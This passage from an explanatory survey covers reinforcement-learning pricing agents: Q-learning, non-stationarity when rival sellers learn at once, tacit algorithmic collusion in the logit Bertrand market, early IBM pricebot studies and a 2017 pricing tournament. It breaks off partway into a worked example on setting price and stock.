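# Non-stationarity among learning agents that set prices and inventories in one market

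## Learning sellers and the markets they are tested in

Many shops, airlines and hotels now use software to set their prices. Airlines have done so for decades, and online marketplaces have spread the practice to small sellers. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, cite a survey of some 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. Older programs follow rules that a person wrote. Newer ones use reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program (the "agent") tries actions, observes what they earn and shifts towards those that earned more. Such a program needs no prior knowledge of how customers respond to prices. Sellers can use the same methods to decide how much stock to order.

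Computer scientists first worked out the theory of these methods for one learner in a world with fixed rules. A market with several learning sellers breaks that assumption. How much a seller earns at a given price depends on its rivals' prices, and if the rivals are also learning, its earlier evidence about that price may no longer hold. This problem, called non-stationarity, leaves open whether prices ever settle and whether they settle at the competitive level. In many simulations they have settled well above it, although nobody instructed the programs to cooperate, and economists disagree about why.

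### One seller and fixed demand

Take a shop without rivals that sells umbrellas and chooses a price every morning. The usual model of its problem is the Markov decision process, which Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set out in textbook form. Its parts are:

- the state $s$, which is what the shop observes before it decides (the weather forecast, say, and yesterday's price);
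- the action $a$, here the price;
- the reward $r$, here the day's profit;
- the transition $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$.

"Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything that matters for predicting what comes next. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability that the shop chooses each price in each state.

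The shop's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected value of $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later profits. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a profit of 1 in every period forever is worth $1/(1-0.95) = 20$. With $\gamma$ near 0, profits after today count for little. Choosing $\gamma$ is awkward when prices change many times a day. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, calculates that a factor of 0.99 per half-hour gives a profit one year away a weight on the order of $10^{-77}$, and therefore trains programs to maximise average profit per period, without discounting.

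A shop that knew the transition probabilities and rewards could compute its best policy directly. Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989, works without that knowledge. The program keeps a table with one entry $Q(s,a)$ for each combination of state and action. The entry estimates the total discounted profit from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each period the program corrects the one entry it has just used:

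$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the state that followed, and $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the highest entry in the table for that new state. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. Suppose the entry for today's price is 100, the shop earns 8, and the highest entry for tomorrow's state is also 100. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the new estimate is $8 + 0.95 \times 100 = 103$. With $\alpha = 0.15$, the entry rises by 15% of the difference, to 100.45.

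A program that always picked the price with the highest entry might never learn that another price earns more. It therefore has to explore by sometimes trying actions whose entries are not the highest. The simplest scheme picks a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and the action with the highest entry otherwise. Exploration costs money in the short run. Since each period corrects only one entry, a large table also takes a long time to fill with good estimates.

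Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning finds the optimal policy under certain conditions. The transition probabilities and the distribution of rewards must stay the same. The program must keep trying every action in every state indefinitely. The learning rates must shrink at the right speed, so that for each state-action pair they sum to infinity while their squares sum to a finite number. A rate of $1/k$ at the $k$-th visit to a pair meets this last condition, but a constant rate does not.

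Pricing experiments often deliberately violate the conditions on exploration and learning rates. In their main experiment, Calvano and colleagues hold $\alpha$ at 0.15 and let exploration fade, so that each entry receives only about 20 random visits on average. These violations matter less than they may seem to, because a constant learning rate often works well in practice and an experimenter could always explore for longer. But the market environment must also be fixed, and once rivals start to learn, no setting in one seller's program can restore that condition.

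### Adding rivals

The Markov game, which Shapley introduced in 1953 as the "stochastic game", extends the Markov decision process to several decision-makers. In each state, each of $n$ agents chooses an action, and the next state and every agent's reward depend on all the actions together. With one agent, it reduces to a Markov decision process. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2025) models airline competition as a Markov game whose state consists of the latest fares and the unsold seats.

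Now look at the game from the position of one seller, $i$, whose program runs ordinary Q-learning and treats the rivals as part of its surroundings. Such a program is an independent learner. Write $a_{-i}$ for the actions of all the other sellers and $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$ for the probability that they choose those actions in state $s$. The transition that seller $i$ experiences is then

$$P_i(s' \mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

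The sum weights everything the rivals might do by its probability. Averaging the game's rewards in the same way gives seller $i$'s expected profit at each of its own prices.

The term $P$ on the right-hand side describes customers and the rules of the market, and it can stay the same indefinitely. The term $\pi_{-i}$ changes whenever a rival updates its policy or alters how much it explores, and $P_i$ generally changes with it. Non-stationarity among learning sellers means that $P_i$, or the corresponding expected reward, depends on time. Albrecht and colleagues point out that the seller's environment also stops being Markovian, because the next state now depends on the history that shaped the rivals' policies as well as on the current state and action.

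A lone Q-learner has a milder version of the problem. It updates each estimate using other estimates that are still changing, but the true values it is trying to estimate stay fixed, whereas they change when rivals are also learning.

If the rivals stop changing their policies, $P_i$ is fixed again and seller $i$ faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Under the remaining conditions, Q-learning will then find the best response, the policy that earns the seller most against those particular rivals. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2018) report in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, the working paper behind the 2020 article, that Q-learning did this in earlier experiments with fixed opponents. When all sellers learn at once, no general theorem guarantees that their policies will stop changing, or that each seller will end with a best response to the others. Both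 may still happen, but researchers can only check afterwards, and they have to check each separately because policies can stop changing even when one seller could earn more with a different policy.

A single program that chose every seller's price would avoid the difficulty, because its environment would be fixed. But its problem would be much larger. With four sellers and 15 possible prices each, it would have to compare $15^4 = 50{,}625$ combinations in every state. If the sellers were competing firms, this approach would also remove the competition, because a program that maximised the sum of their profits would be searching for the prices a monopolist would charge.

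### The standard test market

Most of the pricing experiments share one simulated market, which Frick calls the workhorse of the literature. Two sellers offer similar products and set their prices at the same moment, period after period. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Customers choose between the two products and buying nothing, according to a "logit" formula that gives the share of customers who buy from seller $i$:

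$$d_i = \frac{e^{(v-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(v-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(v-p_2)/\mu} + e^{v_0/\mu}}$$

Seller $i$ charges price $p_i$ and earns profit $r_i = (p_i - c)\,d_i$, where $c = 1$ is the unit cost. Each product has quality $v = 2$ (many papers write $a$ for quality, but here $a$ stands for an action). The appeal of buying nothing, the "outside good", is $v_0 = 0$. The parameter $\mu = 0.25$ measures how different the products seem to customers. As $\mu$ approaches 0, the products become perfect substitutes and everyone buys the cheaper one. With a larger $\mu$, a seller who charges slightly more than its rival loses only some of its customers.

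Two prices serve as reference points. The competitive price, about 1.47 in this market, is the one-period Nash equilibrium price, at which neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price, about 1.93, maximises the two sellers' joint profit. Both depend on the number of sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a four-seller version, in which the competitive price falls to 1.33 and the monopoly price rises to 2.05.

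To compare results, researchers convert profits into a score, the profit gain:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar r - r_C}{r_M - r_C}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average profit per seller, $r_C$ the profit at the competitive price and $r_M$ the profit at the monopoly price. A score of 0 means competitive profit and a score of 1 monopoly profit. The formulas give these values for two sellers:

| Prices | Share of customers, each seller | Customers who buy nothing | Profit, each seller | Profit gain |
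|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1.47 (competitive) | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.223 | 0 |
| Both 1.70 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.304 | 0.71 |
| Both 1.93 (monopoly) | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.337 | 1 |
| Both 2.50 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.160 | −0.55 |
| 1.66 against 1.93 | 0.62 and 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.412 and 0.200 | 0.72 |

The last row shows the incentive to undercut the other seller, which holds prices down. If both sellers charge the monopoly price and one cuts its price to 1.66, its profit rises from 0.337 to 0.412, while the other's drops to 0.200.

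Profit is nearly flat around the monopoly price, so two sellers who charge 1.70, halfway between the landmarks, already earn 71% of the extra profit. Some papers, including *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), apply the same kind of index to prices. These sellers would score only 0.5 on that scale, so the two scales are not interchangeable. A negative profit gain can mean either a price war or, as Lee notes, prices so far above the monopoly level that customers stop buying, as in the fourth row.

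Tabular Q-learning also needs a finite list of prices. The usual list has 15 equally spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97, and it includes neither the exact competitive price nor the exact monopoly price. According to Calvano and colleagues, sellers therefore score about 12% if they both charge the listed price just above the competitive one, and about −2% if they both charge one step less. A higher score does not prove that the programs have learned anything, because few of the listed prices are low enough to produce a low score. Frick compares learned outcomes with a benchmark of 40% for uniform pricing.

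In the basic version, the state is the pair of prices from the previous period, and demand is deterministic. Once seller $i$ has chosen its price, the only unknown part of the next state is the rival's price, so the transition $P_i$ is the rival's policy and changes as the rival learns. Suppose seller $i$ charges 1.70 in a state where the rival charges 1.70 with probability 0.9 and 1.47 with probability 0.1. Seller $i$'s expected profit is about 0.29. If the rival's learning reverses those probabilities, the same price in the same state earns about 0.20, even though the demand function is the same.

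### High prices, tacit collusion and agreement

Any price above the competitive level is supracompetitive, whatever its cause. The best-known cause is a cartel, in which managers agree to keep prices up. Competition law mainly targets cartels. According to *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), many jurisdictions outlaw only explicit agreements to coordinate prices. In tacit collusion, sellers sustain supracompetitive prices without an agreement or direct communication, just by observing and responding to each other's prices.

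The word "sustain" carries much of the meaning, because something has to outweigh the temptation to undercut. In repeated play that something can be the rival's later response. Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price and each will switch to the competitive price for good if the other ever undercuts. A cut to 1.66 then earns an extra 0.075 or so once, and costs about 0.115 in every later period. The cut does not pay if

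$$0.075 \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \times 0.115$$

which holds for any discount factor above roughly 0.4, the same threshold that Calvano and colleagues report. Their programs use 0.95, so sellers this patient have ample reason to keep prices high, provided that each expects the other to retaliate. Milder threats can work as well. Game theorists have shown that patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes as equilibria of a repeated game, competitive and collusive ones among them. It follows that a pair of learners may reach an equilibrium and still charge far more than the competitive price.

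High prices can also result from poor learning, for example when sellers misestimate demand. If two sellers raise their prices together by chance, each loses few customers, because the other has become more expensive too. A program that ignores the rival will estimate that its customers are barely sensitive to price, and will charge more. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that simple pricing routines of this kind can systematically produce prices above the competitive level, without punishments or learned threats. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) traces a family of such results to the same statistical error. The programs treat their payoffs as independent draws from a fixed distribution, even though the market is non-stationary.

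Sellers can also end up charging high prices because they stop exploring too soon. In *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Q-learners with limited experimentation can settle on a stable supracompetitive price, whether or not that price is an equilibrium. Such a seller may keep its price high only because it has never properly learned what a lower one would earn.

Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from tacit collusion by prices alone, so they examine the sellers' policies. In the first test, they switch learning off and compute the best response to each seller's frozen policy. A seller that could earn noticeably more than it does has failed to optimise. In the second, they force one seller to cut its price for a single period and observe how its rival responds. A rival that keeps its price high is easy to exploit, and avoids being undercut only because the first seller has not learned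 to do it. If the rival cuts its own price and later raises it again, its behaviour looks more like collusion. Researchers dispute how much this second test establishes. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that a price drop after a forced cut counts as punishment only if it makes undercutting unprofitable, even for a seller that chooses the best time and size for its cut. They deny that Q-learning sellers generally meet this standard.

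The distinction makes no difference to customers while the high prices last, but it does affect how long they are likely to last. Calvano and colleagues reason that firms would soon discard a program that grossly fails to optimise, but would have no reason to replace one that comes close to a best response. The argument is sound if a firm can tell that its program is underperforming. That is hard to tell from the firm's own sales in a market where every rival is also changing.

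## Two pricing programs that learn at the same time

Suppose that the two sellers in the standard test market, A and B, can charge only three prices: the competitive price of 1.47, the monopoly price of 1.93, and 1.70, which lies halfway between. The demand formula gives A's profit per customer for every combination, counting the customers who buy nothing:

| A's price | B charges 1.47 | B charges 1.70 | B charges 1.93 | B picks at random |
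|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 0.222 | 0.310 | 0.368 | 0.300 |
| 1.70 | 0.184 | 0.304 | 0.412 | 0.300 |
| 1.93 | 0.115 | 0.218 | 0.337 | 0.224 |

If A charges 1.70 and B charges 1.93, for instance, A serves 58.8% of customers at a margin of 0.70 and earns 0.412.

A's best price depends on B's. If B charges 1.93, A's best price is 1.70. If B charges 1.70, A's best price is 1.47 by a small margin, and if B charges 1.47, it is still 1.47, by a clear margin. Two sellers who knew the table and took turns choosing the best one-period reply would lower their prices from 1.93 to 1.70 to 1.47 and stay there.

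A learning program estimates what each price will earn using only its own past profits. Early in training, B explores by charging each price a third of the time, and A earns almost the same average profit at a price of 1.47 (0.2996) as at 1.70 (0.2999). Later B settles at 1.47. A then earns 17% less at 1.70 than at 1.47, so its earlier estimates are no longer accurate.

### Twelve periods with outdated estimates

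Suppose A's program is a Q-learner without memory, which keeps one entry per price and ignores what anyone charged in the previous period. Its discount factor is 0, so each entry estimates a single period's profit. With a learning rate of 0.1, the entry for the price just charged moves a tenth of the way towards the profit just earned. Each entry starts at the average profit for its price during B's exploratory phase. From then on, B always charges 1.47, and A, which has stopped exploring, always charges the price with the highest entry.

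| Period | A charges | A earns | Entry for 1.47 afterwards | Entry for 1.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.2996 | 0.2999 |
| 1 | 1.70 | 0.184 | 0.2996 | 0.2883 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 0.222 | 0.2918 | 0.2883 |
| 3 | 1.47 | 0.222 | 0.2848 | 0.2883 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 0.184 | 0.2848 | 0.2778 |
| 5 | 1.47 | 0.222 | 0.2785 | 0.2778 |
| 6 | 1.47 | 0.222 | 0.2728 | 0.2778 |
| 7 | 1.70 | 0.184 | 0.2728 | 0.2684 |
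| 8 | 1.47 | 0.222 | 0.2677 | 0.2684 |
| 9 | 1.70 | 0.184 | 0.2677 | 0.2599 |
| 10 | 1.47 | 0.222 | 0.2631 | 0.2599 |
| 11 | 1.47 | 0.222 | 0.2589 | 0.2599 |
| 12 | 1.70 | 0.184 | 0.2589 | 0.2523 |

In period 1, program A charges 1.70 because its entry for that price is 0.0003 higher than its entry for 1.47. The profit is lower than the entry, so A lowers the entry and switches to 1.47. The entry for 1.47 is higher only because A has not corrected it yet, since A corrects an entry only when it charges that price. After two periods at 1.47, that entry falls below the one for 1.70, and A returns to the worse price. Over the twelve periods, A charges 1.70 five times and each time earns 0.038 less than it would have at 1.47. At the end, both entries are still too high. The entry for 1.47 is 0.259 when the true figure is 0.222, and the entry for 1.70 is 0.252 when the true figure is 0.184.

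The program recovers slowly, needing eleven trials of 1.70, the last in period 44, before that entry drops below 0.222. In period 47 it tries 1.93 once, because the untouched entry for that price, 0.224, has become the highest of the three. After that it charges 1.47 permanently. B changed its behaviour only once in this time. A rival that was still learning might have changed again well before period 47.

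Most of the trouble comes from correcting one entry at a time. If A could see B's price and knew the demand formula, it could work out what all three prices would have earned and correct every entry each period. After period 1 the entries would be 0.292, 0.288 and 0.213, and A would charge 1.47 from period 2 on. Even partial knowledge can help a lot. Guarino, Jehiel and Symons-Hicks (2025) study algorithmic market makers, programs that quote prices at which they will trade a security. Their programs assume only that a customer who bought at one price would also have bought at a lower one, and update their estimates for untried prices accordingly. Prices converge to the competitive equilibrium in both the simulations and the mathematical analysis.

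### A target that moves

An entry's target is A's expected profit at that price, given the prices B might charge. At a price of 1.70, the target fell from 0.300 to 0.184 when B settled. If the target drifts by a small amount $\delta$ between visits, an entry with learning rate $\alpha$ eventually trails it by about $\delta/\alpha$, which is ten visits' worth of drift at $\alpha = 0.1$. A higher rate shortens the lag but makes the entry react more to chance variation in each period's profit.

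The convergence theorem for a single Q-learner requires learning rates that shrink, but shrinking rates make a learner slow to adjust when its rival's behavior changes. Suppose A used a rate of $1/k$ at the $k$-th visit and tried 1.70 a thousand times while B explored. A's entry for 1.70 would then be the average of everything it earned at that price. Once B settled, A would need more than 2,000 further trials of 1.70 to bring that average below 0.222. With a constant rate of 0.1, it took eleven. Constant rates, which are common in pricing experiments, lose the convergence guarantee but suit a market with learning rivals better.

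B has the same problem with A, so each program is following a target that the other one moves. Whether they can settle depends on the game. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the example of rock-paper-scissors. If one player favours paper, the other learns to favour scissors, the first player then shifts to rock, and so on, because every action loses to some other action. In the three-price market the programs can settle, because best replies lead down to 1.47 and stop there. Some markets have no such resting point, and the first researchers to experiment with learning sellers happened to choose one of them.

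### Old records in the replay buffer

A table is impractical when a seller observes many things at once, so deep Q-learning uses a neural network instead. The program usually trains the network on records it draws at random from a replay buffer. Each record consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. This works well for a lone learner because it uses every observation many times, and the mixture of old and new records makes training more stable.

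When rivals are also learning, many of those records describe behavior the rivals have since abandoned. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 2020, warns that the samples can go out of date quickly. Suppose A's buffer holds 300 records of charging 1.70, all from when B was exploring, and 600 records of charging 1.47, half from that period and half from after B settled. The average profit in the buffer is 0.300 for 1.70 and 0.261 for 1.47, so a network that fits these records well will recommend 1.70. If nothing leaves the buffer, A must charge 1.70 more than 150 times, each time earning less than it would at 1.47, before the averages cross. The stale evidence in the twelve-period example was held in three numbers, but here it is spread across hundreds of records that the network keeps training on.

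Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that independent Q-learners often do well without a replay buffer if each can gradually track the others. Earlier researchers had therefore shortened the buffer or switched it off, which made learning less efficient and less stable. Foerster and colleagues tested two ways of keeping it, using a combat task from the computer game StarCraft in which separate programs control the units of one army.

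One of them weights each record by how likely it would be today:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(b)}$$

A record's weight is the probability that the other agents would now take the recorded action $b$, divided by the probability that they would have taken it when the program stored the record. In the three-price market, B charged 1.47 with probability 1/3 during exploration and now always charges it, so records with B at 1.47 get weight 3, and records with B at 1.70 or 1.93 get weight 0. The weighted average for 1.70 over the old records is 0.184, which equals the current value. But the weights can become very large when a once-rare action becomes common, and then a few records dominate the estimate.

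The other method gives the network a "fingerprint", a small extra input that indicates how old each record is, so that the network can learn different values for different stages of the other agents' training. Both methods made replay work in the StarCraft task, where the units in one army share a reward and a trainer who can look up the probabilities in each unit's policy. The weights are hard for competing firms to compute, because A would need to know the probabilities in B's policy, past and present. A seller can date its own records without help, but the date helps little if the rival changes abruptly or a new rival enters.

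### Exploration as noise

While B explores, A's profit at 1.70 is 0.184, 0.304 or 0.412 with equal probability, depending on the price B tries. With a learning rate of 0.1, A's entry for 1.70 then fluctuates around 0.300 with a standard deviation of about 0.021, while the standard deviation of its entry for 1.47 is about 0.014. The true averages for the two prices differ by only 0.0003, and A would need roughly 100,000 trials of each price to detect that gap by plain averaging. A is therefore about equally likely to favour either price when B settles.

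If B kept exploring in the same way, the noise would average out in time. The greater problem is that A learns to play well against an exploring B, and B will not explore forever. Könönen (2004), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in Markov games*, gives an example with two agents and two actions each. If both choose their first action, they earn 1 and 2. If both choose their second, they earn 2 and 1. If their choices differ, both earn nothing. Against a partner who picks at random, the first agent averages 0.5 with its first action and 1 with its second, while the second agent averages 1 with its first action and 0.5 with its second. Each agent estimates its averages correctly and picks the action with the higher one, so their choices differ and both earn nothing.

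A seller that explores less over time also moves its rival's target, even if its own preferred price stays the same. Suppose B's preferred price is always 1.47, but B picks a random price with probability $\varepsilon$. A's expected profit at 1.70 is then $(1-\varepsilon) \times 0.184 + \varepsilon \times 0.300$, which falls from 0.242 to 0.184 as $\varepsilon$ falls from 0.5 to 0. If B kept $\varepsilon$ constant, A's target would stay fixed, but random prices would reduce both sellers' profits indefinitely.

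### When it helps to remember the rival's last price

A natural response is to add the prices both sellers charged in the previous period to the program's state, so that A can learn a separate value for each situation.

Remembering past prices helps a great deal when B follows a fixed rule that reacts to them. Suppose B always copies A's previous price. If A cuts its price from 1.93 to 1.70, it earns 0.412 once, and then B charges 1.70 as well. With a discount factor of 0.95, A does best to charge 1.93 forever and earn 0.337 each period. A Q-learner that remembers the last prices can learn this, because B's rule makes the next state depend in a fixed way on the current state and A's price. A memoryless Q-learner cannot, even with the same discount factor, because it adds the same estimate of future profit to every price. It therefore ranks prices by what they earn today, which favours a cut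 whenever B charges 1.93.

If B draws its prices at random without regard to the past, its last price does not help A predict the next one, and remembering it makes A's table larger. With three prices, the table holds three values for each of the nine possible pairs of last prices, so it grows from 3 entries to 27. With the usual 15 prices, it grows from 15 entries to 3,375. A then visits each entry less often, and outdated values stay in the table longer.

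Memory does not restore a fixed environment while B's rule is changing, because B may then respond differently to the same pair of prices. Foerster and colleagues observe that A's values would stay fixed if they depended on B's whole policy, and hyper-Q-learning, which Tesauro proposed in 2003, adds an estimate of that policy to the state. But the policy is hard to estimate because it is large, particularly if it is a neural network, and yesterday's price is only one sample from it.

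### The first pricebots

Gerald Tesauro came to the problem through online shopping. In the late 1990s, the first comparison sites, or "shopbots", let customers search dozens of booksellers in seconds. Researchers at IBM expected sellers to respond with "pricebots", programs that adjust prices automatically, and wanted to know how these programs would interact. *Dynamic pricing by software agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) surveys the group's simulations.

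Their main market has five sellers of an identical product that costs nothing to make. A quarter of the buyers look at one price, a quarter compare two, and half compare all five. Each buys from the cheapest seller they find if the price is below their own limit, and these limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A monopolist would charge 0.5. If all five sellers charged that price, each would earn 0.05.

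Kephart and colleagues first ran pricebots that did not learn in the Q-learning sense. The "myoptimal" (myopically optimal) pricebot has information on how buyers behave and on all current prices, and it sets the price that earns the most until another seller changes its price. Five of these pricebots undercut one another in small steps. The cheapest seller attracts 65% of the buyers, so undercutting is profitable until the price falls to about 0.0196. A seller at that price earns $0.65 \times 0.0196 \times 0.98 \approx 0.0125$, and it could earn the same by charging 0.5 to the 5% of buyers who look only at its price, since $0.05 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.0125$. One seller therefore jumps to 0.5, the others undercut it, and the price war starts again. No set of prices is stable in this market, so best replies cycle as in rock-paper-scissors, even without any learning.

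The myoptimal sellers averaged a profit of 0.0337 over the cycle. Five sellers using a cruder pricebot, the "derivative follower", did better, earning 0.0387 each. This program uses no information about buyers or rivals. It keeps moving its price in one direction until its profit falls, then reverses direction. However, when a single myoptimal seller competed with four derivative followers, it earned 0.0690 and the others earned 0.0225 each. Any one firm would gain by switching to the myoptimal program, but if all five switched, all would earn less than before.

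The IBM researchers then turned to Q-learning, because a seller that looked ahead might anticipate its rival's response to undercutting. They reduced the market to two sellers that took turns setting prices, and each Q-learner chose its price after seeing its rival's current one. In this market, two myoptimal sellers earn 0.0892 each, and two sellers in a cartel would earn 0.125 each.

When one Q-learner faces a myoptimal rival, the environment is fixed and the convergence guarantee applies. At a discount factor of 0.5, the Q-learner behaved like its rival while prices were high, undercutting by small steps. But once the rival's price fell below 0.196, the Q-learner dropped its price straight to 0.037. The rival then raised its price back to 0.5, and the Q-learner undercut it from there. Skipping the low-price part of the cycle raised the Q-learner's profit to 0.1089 and the rival's to 0.1076.

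When both sellers used Q-learning, the outcome depended on how much weight they put on the future. With small discount factors, the two policies typically converged to a stable, symmetric pair, each resembling the policy that one Q-learner had found against the myoptimal rival. With moderate or large discount factors, the policies came close to an asymmetric pair that favored one seller, but never reached it. In an example at a discount factor of 0.5, one seller cut its price sharply near the top of the cycle, the other returned to a price of 0.5, and prices never fell below 0.44. The sellers earned 0.1254 and 0.1171, together 97% of what a cartel would make. Meanwhile, the Q-tables kept changing by small, unpredictable amounts.

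Kephart and Tesauro (2000), in *Pseudo-Convergent Q-Learning by Competitive Pricebots*, analysed the two outcomes mathematically using the Bellman error, the gap between a table entry and the value that the reward and the next state's entries imply for it. In the symmetric solution the gap is exactly zero, so updates don't change the table. In the lopsided solution the gap stays small but never vanishes, which they call "pseudo-convergence". A firm watching only its prices could easily mistake this for true convergence. Kephart and Tesauro found nothing like it in ordinary Q-learning with one learner.

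Tesauro and Kephart's later article, *Pricing in Agent Economies Using Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2002), covers three simulated markets, including the shopbot market. Simultaneous learning converged in all three when the discount factor was small, and converged exactly or approximately in some cases when it was large. Price wars became milder or disappeared. In the shopbot market, the discount factor and the starting values determined whether the sellers ended up with the same policy.

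These early experiments were small. According to Kephart and colleagues, a table with one dimension per seller became unmanageable at three sellers, and neural networks had trouble approximating it even for two. In *Multi-Agent Q-Learning and Regression Trees for Automated Pricing Decisions*, Sridharan and Tesauro (2000) replaced the table with regression trees, which sort situations into groups through a series of yes-or-no splits and predict a value for each group.

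In *Learning competitive pricing strategies by multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Kutschinski, Uthmann and Polani (2003) let several kinds of adaptive sellers learn against each other at different levels of competition. Q-learning found good responses to rivals' behaviour but needed a lot of training. The Q-learners had a discount factor of zero, so they could learn which price was best for immediate profit, but the later losses from a price war had no effect on the prices they chose.

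### Letting one seller announce its price

Könönen changed the order of play instead of the learning rule. His version of the shopbot market is a Stackelberg game, in which one seller (the leader) announces its price and the other (the follower) then chooses its own. During training the leader learns values for combinations of both sellers' prices. For each price it might announce, it works out the follower's most profitable reply, and then it announces the price that is best for itself given those replies. The follower doesn't have to guess the leader's price because it sees the announcement before it acts. The leader can calculate the follower's reply, which would look like a drifting probability to an independent learner.

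The sellers in this experiment had 25 possible prices and a unit cost of 0.2. Könönen trained them on every combination of state and prices 1,000 times, then ran 1,000 tests of 100 decisions per seller. The leader's profit rose steadily with the discount factor, and the follower's rose less regularly. Even a discount factor of 0.1 brought a large improvement over 0, so looking a very short way ahead was enough to avoid the worst of the price war.

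This stability depends on strong assumptions. One seller must lead, its announcement must be binding, and it must be able to estimate the follower's profits, which rival firms do not normally publish. In *Multi-Agent Dynamic Pricing in a Blockchain Protocol Using Gaussian Bandits*, Asseman, Kornuta and colleagues (2022) rejected the approach for a real marketplace, where independent firms sell answers to queries about blockchain data and cannot see one another's bids. They used bandits, which are stateless learners that only track which prices have worked well. When three bandits competed in a simulation, they all drifted to nearly the same price, just below what customers were willing to pay. The one that started with the lowest price served the most queries and earned the least. Asseman and colleagues attribute the convergence to the gateway, the software that distributes queries among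 the sellers, rather than to the bandits.

### The 2017 pricing tournament

In all these experiments, the researchers chose both the learners and their opponents. But in a tournament at a 2017 conference of INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, programs by different teams competed against each other. *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Competition* (van de Geer, den Boer and colleagues, 2018) reports the results.

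Eight teams submitted programs to sell one product with unlimited stock. Each program received every seller's past prices but only its own sales, and it had no advance information about customers or rivals. The organisers ran 5,000 simulations. In each simulation, every pair of programs competed in a two-seller market, for a total of 28 contests, and all eight competed in one large market. Every contest lasted 1,000 periods. A program's score was the average of its share of revenue in the large market and its share in the two-seller markets.

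There were three kinds of customers. "Shoppers" bought from the cheapest seller, "loyals" considered only one seller, and "scientists" chose according to a logit formula. Their proportions varied between simulations but stayed fixed within each, and the teams did not know this. So any change during a simulation in the earnings from a given price came from the other programs or from random variation in arrivals and purchases.

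The entrants dealt with that in different ways. OLS treated its rivals as random noise and fitted simple regressions of its sales on its own price. About once in a hundred periods it also set its price to zero, purely to confuse competitors that were trying to predict it. ML, built on machine-learning regressions, discarded all its data at the start of each new round of exploration to guard against change. WLS weighted observations by age and aimed to maximise the difference between its own revenue and that of its strongest rival. LOGIT estimated a customer-choice model and predicted rivals' prices from their past distribution. GREEDY matched the lowest price of the previous period without modelling demand, and had a safeguard against a race to the bottom. B-GRID was a bandit algorithm that chose among ten fixed prices.

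Average revenue per period in some of the two-seller contests shows how much the opponent mattered:

| Revenue of | against LOGIT | against OLS | against ML | against WLS | against B-GRID | average, all seven rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOGIT | – | 252 | 242 | 96 | 319 | 234 |
| OLS | 235 | – | 295 | 249 | 265 | 240 |
| ML | 249 | 221 | – | 186 | 236 | 213 |
| WLS | 153 | 257 | 317 | – | 361 | 240 |
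| B-GRID | 196 | 247 | 306 | 181 | – | 230 |

LOGIT earned more than three times as much against B-GRID as against WLS. LOGIT out-earned OLS, OLS out-earned ML, and ML out-earned LOGIT. WLS beat all seven opponents, yet on average it earned no more than OLS, which beat only ML and B-GRID. WLS won partly by keeping prices so low that neither seller earned much. WLS and LOGIT together took in 249 per period, less than half the combined revenue of WLS and B-GRID.

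The ranking changed again when all eight programs competed in one market. LOGIT came first and GREEDY, which had been mediocre in pairs, came second. OLS fell to last. Each seller's loyal customers made up about a sixth of all customers with two sellers but only about a twenty-fourth with eight, so a program that ignored its rivals lost far more by pricing too high. OLS was the most expensive seller in 60% of the periods, and LOGIT was the cheapest, or tied for cheapest, in 55%.

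LOGIT won overall, but the tournament is weak evidence about which kind of learning is best. LOGIT's model happened to resemble the way the scientists chose, and B-GRID was hurt by a coarse list of prices that kept it from charging less than 10. ML did worse because it guarded against shifts in demand that never came. GREEDY kept following LOGIT's low prices down until a safeguard pushed its own price back up, and van de Geer and colleagues suspect that LOGIT would have earned substantially less without GREEDY's safeguard.

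## One seller that must set both price and stock

The sellers in the 2017 tournament had unlimited stock, but most shops have to buy goods before they can sell them. Raising the price then earns more on each unit sold but leaves more units on the shelf, where they take up space, spoil or go out of fashion.

Suppose a shop holds 140 units and has two weeks to sell them. At price $p$ it sells $100-10p$ units a week, and it pays 3 to dispose of each unit left at the end. The shop has already paid for the stock, so that cost no longer matters. If it charges the same price in both weeks, and that price is at least 3 so that stock does not run out, its profit is

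$$p\,(200-20p)-3\,\bigl(140-(200-20p)\bigr)=180+140p-20p^2$$

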